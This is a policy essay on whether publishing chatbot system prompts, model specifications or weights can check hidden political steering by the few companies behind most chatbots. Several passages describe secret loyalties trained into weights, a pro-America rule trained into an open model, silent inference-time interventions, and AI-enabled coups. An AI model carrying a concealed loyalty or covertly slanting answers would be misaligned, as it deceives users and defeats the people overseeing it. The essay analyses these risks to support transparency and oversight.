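# Disclosure rules for model weights and system prompts as a check on concentrated control of chatbots

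## What decides a chatbot's answer, and who can see it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use a large language model to generate their answers. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers its developer arrives at by training it on text. The company that runs the chatbot (the operator) also puts instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and users usually never see them. Disclosure rules would require companies to publish the system prompt, release the weights or open either to inspection. Supporters hope these rules would make it harder for a company, or one person inside it, to secretly slant what millions of people read about politics.

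Few companies could do this on a large scale. In October 2026 ChatGPT received 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest general-purpose assistants, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, according to Similarweb estimates in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a monthly count by the marketing agency Momentic. ChatGPT's share was down from 73.1% a year earlier, but the three companies' combined share rose from about 89% to 93%. The count leaves out Meta's assistant inside its own apps and Chinese services such as Doubao and Qwen, so the worldwide shares are somewhat lower. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which covers 37 countries but not China, treats the same three sites as essentially all chatbot web traffic, partly because people who use other chatbots nearly always visit one of the three as well. About 28% of the population in those countries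 used them in January 2026, up from 18% a year before. Phone app use is similarly concentrated, but with DeepSeek in the top three instead of Claude. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, puts ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek at nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps early in the year.

Concentrated control here means that a handful of companies choose the weights, instructions and settings behind most of the answers people get. Hidden influence means that someone with power over a model steers its answers without telling users. Either can exist without the other. For example, a dominant company can announce its slant in a public document, and a tiny start-up can secretly add a sponsor's message to its prompt. Disclosure rules address hidden influence. They leave a company's control intact, and it will loosen only if users, customers or regulators react to what the company discloses.

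### One question, from keyboard to screen

When a user asks a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, the chatbot's software places the question inside a longer text before passing it to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, sorts the parts of this text by sender. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. When instructions conflict, system messages take priority over developer messages, which take priority over user messages. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know that system and developer messages exist. Even a developer who pays for access may not know what system messages OpenAI has inserted.

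Those messages may well affect the answer to the wage question. Anthropic includes explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. In an account of its work on even-handedness, it reports that the system prompt can make "a substantial difference" to Claude's responses, though the method isn't foolproof. Anthropic publishes this prompt, but most providers keep theirs confidential, and some instruct the model not to reveal it (Neumann, Pi and Singh, *Who Controls the Conversation?*, 2026).

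The answer also depends on material that differs from user to user. Many chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations (memory), and if the notes record that this user owns a restaurant, the answer may dwell on payroll costs. If the chatbot searches the web, its software adds the pages it finds to the model's input, using a search service the operator chose. In a long conversation, ChatGPT drops some of the earlier messages, and the user may not know which ones the model can still use.

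The software may also choose which of several models answers the question. In some cases the chosen model reasons before answering, and OpenAI shows users only a summary of that reasoning, if it shows them any of it at all. The model runs the assembled text through its weights and produces the answer piece by piece. A filter may then check the answer and block it before it reaches the screen.

### The answer as a draw

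Ask the same question twice and the wording will differ, sometimes the substance too, because the software picks each piece of text partly at random. It is therefore more accurate to think of a chatbot as having a distribution of possible answers than as having one answer:

p(answer | question, system prompt, other context; weights, settings)

The letter p stands for the probability of a particular answer, and the vertical bar means "given". The text that goes into the model is listed between the bar and the semicolon. It consists of the user's question, the operator's system prompt, and other context, which covers memory notes, retrieved pages, files and the earlier conversation. The weights and settings, listed after the semicolon, turn this text into an answer. The weights are numbers set by training. The settings, short for deployment settings, are everything else the operator fixes when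 running the model, such as filters, the rule for choosing a model, the choice of search sources, and temperature, which controls how often the software picks a next word other than the most likely one.

For the text that a single model generates, before any filter acts on it, the probability breaks down into steps. Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on everything before it:

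p(answer | …) = p(token 1 | …) × p(token 2 | token 1, …) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, …) × …

A small change in the probability of an early token can affect the whole reply, because an answer that opens with "Probably not" will continue differently from one that opens with "Yes".

On this view, influencing a chatbot means shifting the distribution of its answers, which a reader who sees only one answer can hardly notice. In an invented example, an operator's instruction raises the share of answers favourable to a wage increase from 50% to 60%. A tester would need close to 400 answers from each version, with and without the instruction, to tell them apart by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference).

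Publishing the system prompt reveals only one of the things that determine a chatbot's answer. It lets everyone see an instruction to favour one side on wages, for example. But a chatbot whose prompt asks for balance may still lean left or right, because the developer can train a lean into the weights beforehand. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay that the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 after xAI's chatbot Grok began raising South African politics unprompted, concedes that publishing prompts deters quick edits but that a company willing to plan ahead could train in the bias and escape a rule about prompts altogether. A published prompt also goes out of date quickly, because operators can edit it instantly. Neumann and colleagues document xAI adding and removing political instructions in Grok's prompt several times within one week of July 2025.

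Publishing the weights lets anyone with enough hardware estimate the distribution of answers to any question under any system prompt, and compare the answers with and without a particular instruction. But the weights don't show which instruction a given operator actually uses. A business can download a published model, write a slanted prompt for it and offer the result under its own brand, and an outsider with the same weights couldn't detect the prompt from them. Even with both the prompt and the weights, the outsider lacks the memory notes, retrieved pages and settings behind a particular user's answer.

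### How a written specification reaches the weights

Companies already publish model specifications, which state how the developer intends a model to behave (Anthropic calls its own a constitution). A specification is not a separate term in the formula because it affects answers through training, which sets the weights.

The AI Futures Project outlines the usual procedure. The company writes down the values it wants, and staff and AI systems turn the document into thousands of questions with good and bad answers. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the weights so that the model imitates the good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the weights are adjusted towards those that score well. The process often takes weeks or months. Anthropic uses Claude to produce much of the material, including documents that explain Claude's constitution, conversations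 in which the constitution might apply, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses.

An experiment from November 2026 shows how thoroughly training can build such a document's rules into a model's weights. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, wrote constitutions with five rules, one of which was "Be Pro-America", and trained them into gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing the rules. Then they had the original model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt, kept the answers that complied, and trained on those answers without the constitution. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another AI system scored answers against the rules. Given a choice between an American and a foreign company, the finished models almost always picked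 the American one, which the original rarely did. Publishing the system prompt would not have revealed this preference, because it came from the weights. The test was crude, though, because it used forced choices and a small model. The models also hadn't been trained to hide the preference, and those trained on one version of the constitution cited it when asked for their reasons.

In a similar case outside the laboratory in late 2025, involving a much more benign text, a user named Richard Weiss was probing the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 and got it to reproduce a long statement of values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and in January 2026 it published the full constitution. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt.

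A specification discloses the behaviour the company intended, which may differ from what the weights produce. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) distinguishes intended behaviour from enacted behaviour for this reason. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several causes of the gap: training lags behind revisions of the text, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that later lead it to behave wrongly. Conflicts within the specification are another cause. Anthropic found that when two principles conflict and the text does not settle which takes priority, the training signal becomes less clear and models resolve the conflict in different ways. A question about the minimum wage could easily create such a conflict, for example between balance and accuracy.

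Outsiders can still compare an answer with the published text and ask whether a slant is a mistake or a policy. In its specification, OpenAI also promises never to use hidden system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principle but does not require it.

### Same weights, different product

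OpenAI notes that its specification describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much can depend on the parts outside the model. The company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists. It described them as the same underlying model, but they had different safeguards. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests, and those that touched on hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time. Someone with only Fable 5's weights could not have predicted what answers its users would get on those subjects.

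The launch also included a safeguard that gave users no notice. It silently downgraded some requests about building advanced AI, which Fortune (2026) traced to a passage in the system card, the long safety document that accompanies a release. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the rule publicly, but a researcher who received a worse answer had no sign of it. After complaints, the company apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. For the current Fable models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* promises a notice when a conversation switches models and a label naming the model that answered. The classifiers also examine memory, search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. None of the listed subjects is political, but an operator could use the same machinery to send questions about an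 election or a wage law to a different model.

### Open weights and open source

A closed model is one whose weights the company keeps private, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do with their leading models. Users and businesses reach it over the internet on the company's terms. Anyone may download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, which is how Khursheed and colleagues could retrain one of OpenAI's. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. Its author has an interest in the comparison, as an employee of Reflection, a company that has signed an open letter in favour of open weights. The article also cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of American enterprises' use of language models through programming interfaces. This concentration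 matters because a bank's or a newspaper's own chatbot often runs on rented weights, with that business's instructions added to the provider's.

Open weights disclose less than open source, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which anyone can rebuild the program. A model's weights are closer to the finished program, and they consist of billions of numbers that people can't read as they would code. A developer can release them and withhold the training data, the training code and the specification. Someone who downloads the model can observe that it favors one side in debates about wages without learning whether the developer intended this or it was an unintended result of the training data.

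### Disclosure to whom

Neumann and colleagues stress that transparency depends on what a company reveals, to whom and how. Publishing a system prompt lets journalists quote it, rivals compare it with their own and users decide whether to leave, but it also helps attackers. Neumann and colleagues grant that secrecy can have legitimate purposes, such as protecting proprietary methods and stopping people from getting around safety rules. Publishing weights is riskier than publishing a prompt, because a company can stop using a prompt but cannot recall files that strangers have copied.

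A company can instead disclose to a regulator in confidence. This keeps sensitive text private, and an agency with legal powers can demand documents that no company would volunteer. But whether this protects public debate depends on the agency. A government agency is a poor choice as the only recipient if the government wants chatbots to favor its views.

The remaining candidate is a vetted auditor, an outside specialist whom a company or an agency admits under agreed terms. Auditors with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can, but perhaps in larger numbers or with the filters off. White-box access lets them inspect the weights and the model's internal activity. Neither kind of access requires the company to publish anything. The AI Futures Project suggests combining publication with outside review for specifications. The company would publish the text with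 dangerous passages blacked out, such as a list of bomb-making methods, and outside experts would confirm that nothing else was blacked out. The public would then have to trust the experts' word about the hidden passages and the company's choice of experts.

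## The argument that publishing prompts and specifications limits hidden control

People who disagree about most AI policy have asked companies for much the same disclosures. In October 2024, weeks after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about the bill, jointly called for companies to publish their model specifications. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they argued that a published specification lets users tell intended behaviour from mistakes and helps outsiders spot problems early. Their main reason was the democratic one that people deserve to know what goals companies train into systems that may soon be used throughout the economy and government. Three later proposals reach similar conclusions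 in response to a chatbot scandal, a complaint about left-wing bias and a fear of coups.

### What the three proposals ask for

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their system prompts and specifications, and wants governments to consider requiring both. It starts with prompts because they are the easiest way for a rogue employee or an impulsive chief executive to interfere with a chatbot. Beyond the Grok incident involving South Africa, it worries that a user who asks a chatbot for comfort might get a plug for a brand-name antidepressant. The group also expects AI to eventually far exceed human abilities, and in its war games the outcome sometimes depends on whose orders the system must follow under its specification. A specification might require the system to obey the chief executive in everything, or only in lawful decisions made through normal company procedures. If the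 specification is public, people can object before the difference matters. The group expects that a mandate in any one large market would make companies disclose worldwide.

In *AI Transparency*, a brief for the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) cite tests in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left. They fear that AI companies will control information as they believe social media platforms did when they removed Trump and censored dissenting views on COVID. They want Congress to make the largest developers publish a "system specification" covering training objectives and intended values, policies for different kinds of content, known limitations, and later changes that shape the model's answers. The government would not choose the values, but they argue that Americans deserve to know which values the developers chose.

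Burtell and Mahmood offer thin evidence that executives slant models on purpose. They cite only a reply by OpenAI's Sam Altman to a suggestion that ChatGPT should favour "better policies" ("thanks for the feature request; we'll do it"), which reads like a joke. But they also want companies to publish the results of tests for ideological neutrality. This would help even if nobody slanted a model deliberately, because a specification can't list a lean that the developer never intended.

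*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers a much more extreme danger: that a small group, or even one person, could use AI far more capable than today's to seize a country. One way would be to give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) applies the term only when someone has deliberately caused a model to favour a particular person or organisation and the people affected don't know. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert a fixed sentence whenever a certain senator's name comes up, while one with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods.

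The agenda's example from a live product is Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model could identify its developer. If so, it was not a secret loyalty under the agenda's definition, though it affected users who didn't know about it in much the same way as one would.

Forethought wants companies to always show users the specification of the model they are using, and to publish evidence of how well the model follows it. It says the specification should contain no provisions for subtly influencing users. It also wants companies to disclose what their most advanced systems can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing power. These disclosures go much further than what the AI Futures Project asks for. They matter because the specification of a public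 chatbot would reveal little about a more powerful model that the company keeps for itself.

### How publication is supposed to restrain a company

All three proposals depend on the same chain of events. A company publishes the text, someone outside reads it and recognises the steering, and then users, courts, investors or staff penalise the company. A company that expects this may never write the instruction.

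Publication only helps if the text is the one the company actually uses and is kept up to date. xAI changed Grok's political instructions several times in one week, so a monthly release would have missed some versions. A commenter on Zvi's blog review *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that a public specification is "basically useless" unless the company commits to keeping it public, because the company could otherwise switch to a secret one later without breaking any promise. Businesses that build on a model also add their own prompts and sometimes their own training. Alan Chan suggests in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that specifications from these businesses might be more useful to the public than the original developer's.

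Somebody then has to read the published text, but a few journalists, researchers and rival companies may be enough. Chan warns that outsiders may lack the time or technical background to understand what companies publish. People often turn to the text after noticing a change in the chatbot's answers. In July 2025 Grok users complained that the chatbot had moved to the right, and Fortune (2025) connected the complaints to new lines in its prompt instructing it to assume some media information was biased.

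Steering can be hard to recognise even in a published prompt. An order to accept a "white genocide" narrative is obviously wrong, but an instruction to distrust the media could pass for healthy scepticism. A prompt's effects are also hard to predict from its wording. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A published prompt is therefore valuable partly because outsiders can experiment with it.

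Even when people recognise the steering, the company may lose few users. Burtell and Mahmood expect consumers to "vote with their feet", which requires a comparable chatbot without the same slant. Three companies receive most of the traffic, so there may be few to choose from. Leaving can also mean giving up months of saved memory, and an employee may have no say in which chatbot the office uses. Some users will like the slant, which The Decoder describes in Grok's case as tailored to its audience on X. Disclosure won't drive those users away, although they will at least know about the slant.

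Burtell and Mahmood also count on the courts. If companies publish their safeguards and test results, an injured person can show that a defendant fell below the industry's known standards. This seems promising for defamation or harm to a child, but much less so for political influence, because a person nudged by a chatbot towards supporting a tax cut has no obvious injury to sue over. Courts become more relevant if the company lied about what it was doing.

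The best evidence for this argument comes from child safety. In August 2025 a whistleblower leaked Meta's internal rules for its chatbots to Reuters. The document, about 200 pages long, allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages only after journalists asked about them. Anyone who read the text could see the problem without a statistical test, but few political instructions are that blatant. Because the text was leaked, the case also supports protecting leakers at least as much as it supports routine publication.

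### Steering that moves into training

The main objection is that a company that must publish its prompt will put the slant somewhere else, most likely in the weights. The more companies that would do this, the weaker the case for publishing prompts.

Suppose ten companies want to slant their chatbots' answers about a referendum, five through the prompt and five through training. With nothing published, outsiders discover 20% of the slanted prompts, through leaks or suspicious answers, and 10% of the trained slants. A new rule then makes companies publish their prompts. There is a 90% chance that a competent person reads a given prompt and an 80% chance that this person recognises the slant, so reading exposes 72% of slanted prompts. Together with the old ways of finding out, this gives:

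chance of detecting a slanted prompt = 1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.78

The chance of detecting a trained slant stays at 10%, because the published prompt contains no trace of it.

| What the five prompt users do | Slants attempted | Slants undetected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: all five use the prompt | 10 | 8.5 |
| Rule: all five switch to training | 10 | 9.0 |
| Rule: four switch, one gives up | 9 | 8.1 |
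| Rule: two switch, three give up | 7 | 6.3 |

With these numbers, the rule backfires only if all five switch. If even one gives up, fewer slants go undetected than before. However, the example treats all slants as equally harmful, and a slant trained into the model may be subtler and last longer.

If prompts were published, many people who would have hidden instructions in them might give up rather than train the behavior into the model. Editing a prompt takes minutes and perhaps one person, while training takes weeks or months and usually a team. A business that rents a model may have no way to train it at all. Forethought judged in 2025 that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice.

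An experiment by Khursheed and colleagues with pro-American rules suggests that a simple political lean is easier to train into a model than a loyalty that the model conceals. Companies that switch from prompts to training will also tend to be the ones with a long-term plan and the skill to carry it out. Publishing prompts therefore mostly stops careless and impulsive abuses. The AI Futures Project points out that the most flagrant abuses so far were of this kind, though careless abuses are also the most likely to be discovered.

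A company can also alter a model's answers while it is running, without changing the weights or the standard prompt. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* (2026) draws this lesson from the silent safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic said might work by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. An operator could use similar methods to make an impartial model favour a government on certain questions, or only when it talks to supporters of one party. The operator could switch these methods on and off quickly, and most users would never encounter them. Forethought proposes that companies publish a specification for the whole system, including such interventions, and pledge not to use undisclosed ones. It admits that this would provide rather weak protection until outsiders can verify the pledge.

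### Making a false specification costly

The usual reply to the training objection is that companies should publish their specifications too. Chan accepts that a published specification is unlikely to disclose a secret loyalty, but a company that secretly trained in a slant would have to publish something false. OpenAI, for example, states in its specification that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". If it trained ChatGPT to favour a candidate, it would be misleading customers and investors in writing, which is legally riskier than keeping quiet.

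The AI Futures Project thinks ordinary corporate law can deal with companies that lie about their specifications. Car makers could lie about emissions and food companies about calories, but most are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and consumers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. The comparison is imperfect. Testers can measure a chatbot's bias, as inspectors can measure calories, but the company can always blame the bias on a training error. OpenAI, for example, could take several innocent explanations from its own list of reasons why models depart from its specification. Proving that a company lied therefore requires evidence of what it intended.

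Companies could also make their specifications too vague to contradict. Chan worries that pressure to demonstrate compliance would encourage this, or lead companies to leave out behaviour that is hard to train. He wants them to report serious violations, as well as test results from before and after release for each behaviour in the specification. A long record would make it harder for companies to pass off a persistent bias as an accident.

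Even without a court case, critics can cite a published standard when a company seems to violate it. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should make clear when it isn't helping as well as it can, and Forethought notes that the silent safeguard on Fable 5 plausibly conflicted with that. But critics knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and a company with worse motives would have kept it secret.

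Evidence of intent will mostly have to come from staff. In the AI Futures Project's example, a chief executive publishes a law-abiding specification but tells the training team to make the model follow his personal orders. A team member reports this and collects a reward, and the company faces charges of at least securities fraud. Burtell and Mahmood propose protecting employees who report broken transparency commitments to the authorities, and suggest giving these employees a share of any penalty. Without a published specification, an employee who sees slanted training data may have no broken commitment to report.

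How well this backstop works depends on how many people know. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows about a secret slant has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With n people in the know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This comes to 64% for twenty people and about 10% for two. Automation could shrink the group, because a chief executive who can give the job to AI systems needs fewer human accomplices. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes frontier models as increasingly automating the development of their successors. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes the same point about the state. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and AI systems in their place might have obeyed. A footnote applies the same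 concern to companies.

Forethought wants companies to train their models to refuse to help insert secret loyalties and to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This should help while the models are trustworthy, but not once someone has compromised them.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), a supplement to a scenario that Kokotajlo discussed with Lawfare, is more radical. It would make nearly all frontier AI research public, including code and records of training runs, but not the weights. Anyone who suspected a hidden aim could then look for evidence in the published material. The plan very roughly estimates that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects elsewhere, and it expects the leading companies to object. In 2025 the AI Futures Project called publishing the whole training process impractical and settled for publishing the specification.

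### Who checks the blacked-out passages

None of the three proposals requires companies to publish everything, and the AI Futures Project's plan to redact dangerous passages in specifications relies on outside experts to vouch for the redactions. Prompts seem to need less protection. When Anthropic began publishing Claude's prompts, some people in the industry worried that this would help attackers, but Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University, said in ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* that publication mattered more than the risk.

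A working example of outside checking already exists, although it involves risk reports rather than specifications. In 2025 Anthropic published a redacted report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read both the full and redacted versions and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. It also saw a draft internal review, interviewed key employees, and publicly criticised parts of Anthropic's reasoning as possibly overconfident. METR (2026) also received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and for a later review it used five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report.

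These reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and reviewers may not be free to tell the public what they find. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who had recently run a large outside review of AI companies, criticizes the requirement that evaluators justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. A reviewer checking for weapons risks who came across an instruction about an election might have trouble reporting it.

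The choice of reviewer also matters politically. Weapons scientists can confirm that a hidden passage is about weapons, but they have no special authority on whether an instruction about immigration is fair. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* warns that government auditors might share the company's politics and see no reason to object. Forethought proposes sharing sensitive specifications with several groups, including company employees, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties. A simpler rule would forbid companies from redacting instructions about parties, candidates or public policy, since it is hard to think of one that would be dangerous to publish.

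### Power that disclosure leaves in place

A company that publishes its instructions can still change them whenever it likes. xAI released Grok's prompt after the South Africa episode in May 2025, and in July it was again rewriting the chatbot's political instructions, partly in response to Musk's complaints about its answers. Publication let outsiders document the changes but didn't stop them. Zvi makes a similar point about OpenAI's specification, which ranks the company's own instructions above everyone else's. He calls the company's instructions "essentially a full backdoor", because whoever can write them controls the model.

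Exposing an ordinary political slant may still be enough. Voters can discount what a chatbot tells them, and a company can reverse a bad instruction in an afternoon. Burtell and Mahmood leave the remedy to consumers and courts, partly because they don't want the government to decide what counts as neutral.

Publishing specifications is much less reassuring if the concern is a coup. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* says that in a constitutional crisis a public specification could "go out of the window very quickly". The AI Futures Project considers a chief executive who rewrites the specification after becoming more powerful than the government, and can only hope that a well-trained AI would refuse the order.

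Forethought therefore combines transparency with measures that divide power. It recommends independent boards, contracts that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects, and military AI from several suppliers. It also wants companies to share access to their most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes publishing the underlying algorithms, partly to help competitors catch up, which would give dissatisfied users alternatives. A published prompt or specification helps competitors far less, and people who dislike its contents still depend on the few companies that can afford to build a rival model.

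## The argument over releasing model weights

Published weights would give those people an alternative. Few companies can pay to train a leading model, but once one releases its model's weights, others can run and retrain the model without paying for the original training. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

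Seger's point concerns control, but supporters of open weights also make three claims relevant to hidden influence, which they often treat as one. They say that anyone can run an open model without its owner's prompt or surveillance, that anyone can inspect it, and that its owner can't withdraw it or secretly change it. A person can have one of these benefits without the others. For example, someone who chats with an open model on a company's website may gain from other people's inspections but has no privacy from that company.

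### Running a model without its owner

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, argues for open-weight models on privacy grounds in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to plan a protest in one night. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her queries, the authorities can ask the company for them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Her queries stay on her laptop if she runs a downloaded model there instead. Closed models also generally require a card from a bank the company trusts, which by Gladstein's account excludes billions of people.

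Gladstein reports that in the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of prominent rights advocates, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Activists have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and online museums for political prisoners. His account is one practitioner's testimony rather than a study, and he concedes that local AI is still at an early stage. Models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

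His argument is mostly about surveillance, but privacy also makes some steering harder. An operator that knows who is asking can answer supporters of one party differently from everyone else. The developer of a downloaded model never learns who is using it, and everyone has the same weights. The developer can still train the model to react to something in the text, such as a senator's name or a remark that gives away the user's politics, but it can't look up the user's account or adjust its targeting as a campaign develops.

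A person who runs a model privately also writes its system prompt. No operator can send the minimum-wage question to a weaker model, choose which web pages the model reads or add a hidden instruction to favour one side. The app that runs the model could do some of this, so the user has to trust the app. Running a model privately therefore removes most of the hidden influence that a company can add after training. It doesn't remove a slant in the weights, so a dissident who runs a slanted model on her laptop still gets slanted answers.

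### Inspecting it

Releasing the weights helps outsiders detect a lean in the model itself. Outsiders who test a hosted chatbot depend on accounts that the company can limit or close, and the company may change the model between tests. A tester with a copy of the weights can collect the several hundred answers needed to detect a modest shift on the wage question, then publish the method so that others can repeat it on the same model years later. The tester can also retrain the model and examine its internal activity, although finding a deliberately hidden aim is much harder than measuring an ordinary lean.

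People who never download the weights benefit too, because one competent group can find a slant and warn everyone. Open weights also let outsiders compare how different companies run the same model, which closed models don't allow. If five companies host the same open model and one company's version gives markedly different answers about an election, that company must have added or changed something, and a journalist can ask what it was.

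Some experts compare open models with Linux, the open-source operating system, whose large community finds and repairs its flaws. The comparison makes open weights look somewhat better than they are, because nobody can identify the numbers that cause a political lean the way a programmer can identify a faulty line of code. Retraining the model may also change other behaviour, and only people who switch to the retrained copy get the repair.

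The largest limitation of releasing weights is that inspecting one company's model reveals very little about another company's chatbot. Researchers could study DeepSeek's models for years and learn very little about a slant in ChatGPT.

### A copy that nobody can recall

In June 2026 an export restriction led to what the researcher Nathan Lambert called the "effective banning" of Claude Fable 5 (*GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, 2026). The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 at about the same time, and Lambert thought it was taking advantage of anger at Anthropic over the safeguard that silently gave some AI researchers worse answers. Once people have downloaded a model, a government can forbid them to use it but can't switch off their copies, and the developer can't quietly make those copies worse.

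Releasing model weights is a check on political steering because a developer cannot slip new instructions into a downloaded model in the week before a referendum, as xAI could with the version of Grok it hosts.

But once weights are released, nobody can force a correction on users either. A developer that discovers an unintended bias in its model can publish a better version, and some people will keep running the old one.

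Copies of released models also become outdated. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry finds that Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 reached the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown 6–7 months before. Open models also trail by a few months on general ability, and the top eight models on one widely used leaderboard are all closed. A gap of months makes open models a credible alternative. Developers can't withdraw the models they have already released, but if they stopped releasing new ones, users would keep what they had and fall further behind every month.

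New users also need somewhere to download the file. Gladstein writes that no one can stop people from getting a model from a site like Hugging Face, the main library of open models. He also mentions that the chip maker Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face.

### Who can actually run one

The size of the leading models limits how widely open weights spread power. A computer needs enough fast memory to hold all the weights:

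memory needed ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while a good laptop might have 32. An operator would need at least eight specialised chips with 140 gigabytes each, plus extra memory for the conversations. Compressing the weights to half a byte each halves the memory needed for them but usually lowers quality somewhat. At that level of compression, a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 16 billion weights, with no room for anything else, which fits Gladstein's complaint about phones.

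Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the hardware to run the most capable open models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. A single user willing to accept slower responses could manage with much less, but the organisations that gain most from open weights are universities, newspapers, companies and governments. They could run a leading model for thousands of people without permission from OpenAI or Google.

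People without the hardware to run an open-weight model have to rent it or use a model that someone else hosts. The operator of a hosted model can read users' questions and add a system prompt. Open weights still give these users a choice of operators, which helps if they know they have the choice and can tell a trustworthy host from a bad one.

Most people haven't run their own copy of a model. The three chatbots that dominate web traffic, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all use closed models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but people who use its popular app get the company's hosted service, including whatever instructions and filters it adds. If 2% of a chatbot's users moved to private copies, a hidden instruction would still reach the other 98%. Those remaining users would be safer only if the company feared losing more customers, or if researchers found something in the weights that also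 applied to the hosted version.

Seger's argument seems right about organisations but rather optimistic about individuals. A bank or a newspaper that dislikes its supplier's slant can switch to another model. The typical ChatGPT user could in theory do the same, but will probably never hear about the slant or know how to switch.

### Censorship in Chinese open models

The alternative to an American company is often a Chinese one. Webster names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as cheaper, customisable competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes Alibaba's Qwen models as widely adopted. Chinese companies have several reasons to give their weights away. Free models attract investors and talented staff, and Qwen's users may become customers of Alibaba's cloud business. Restrictions on chip sales to China also make it hard for these companies to serve large numbers of users while training their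 next models, so it suits them to let others run the models.

Webster writes that these models have "some degree of political discipline" in the weights when they are released. China also has unusually detailed rules for censoring and monitoring AI services hosted within the country. A foreigner who downloads a model escapes those rules but still gets whatever political discipline was trained into it.

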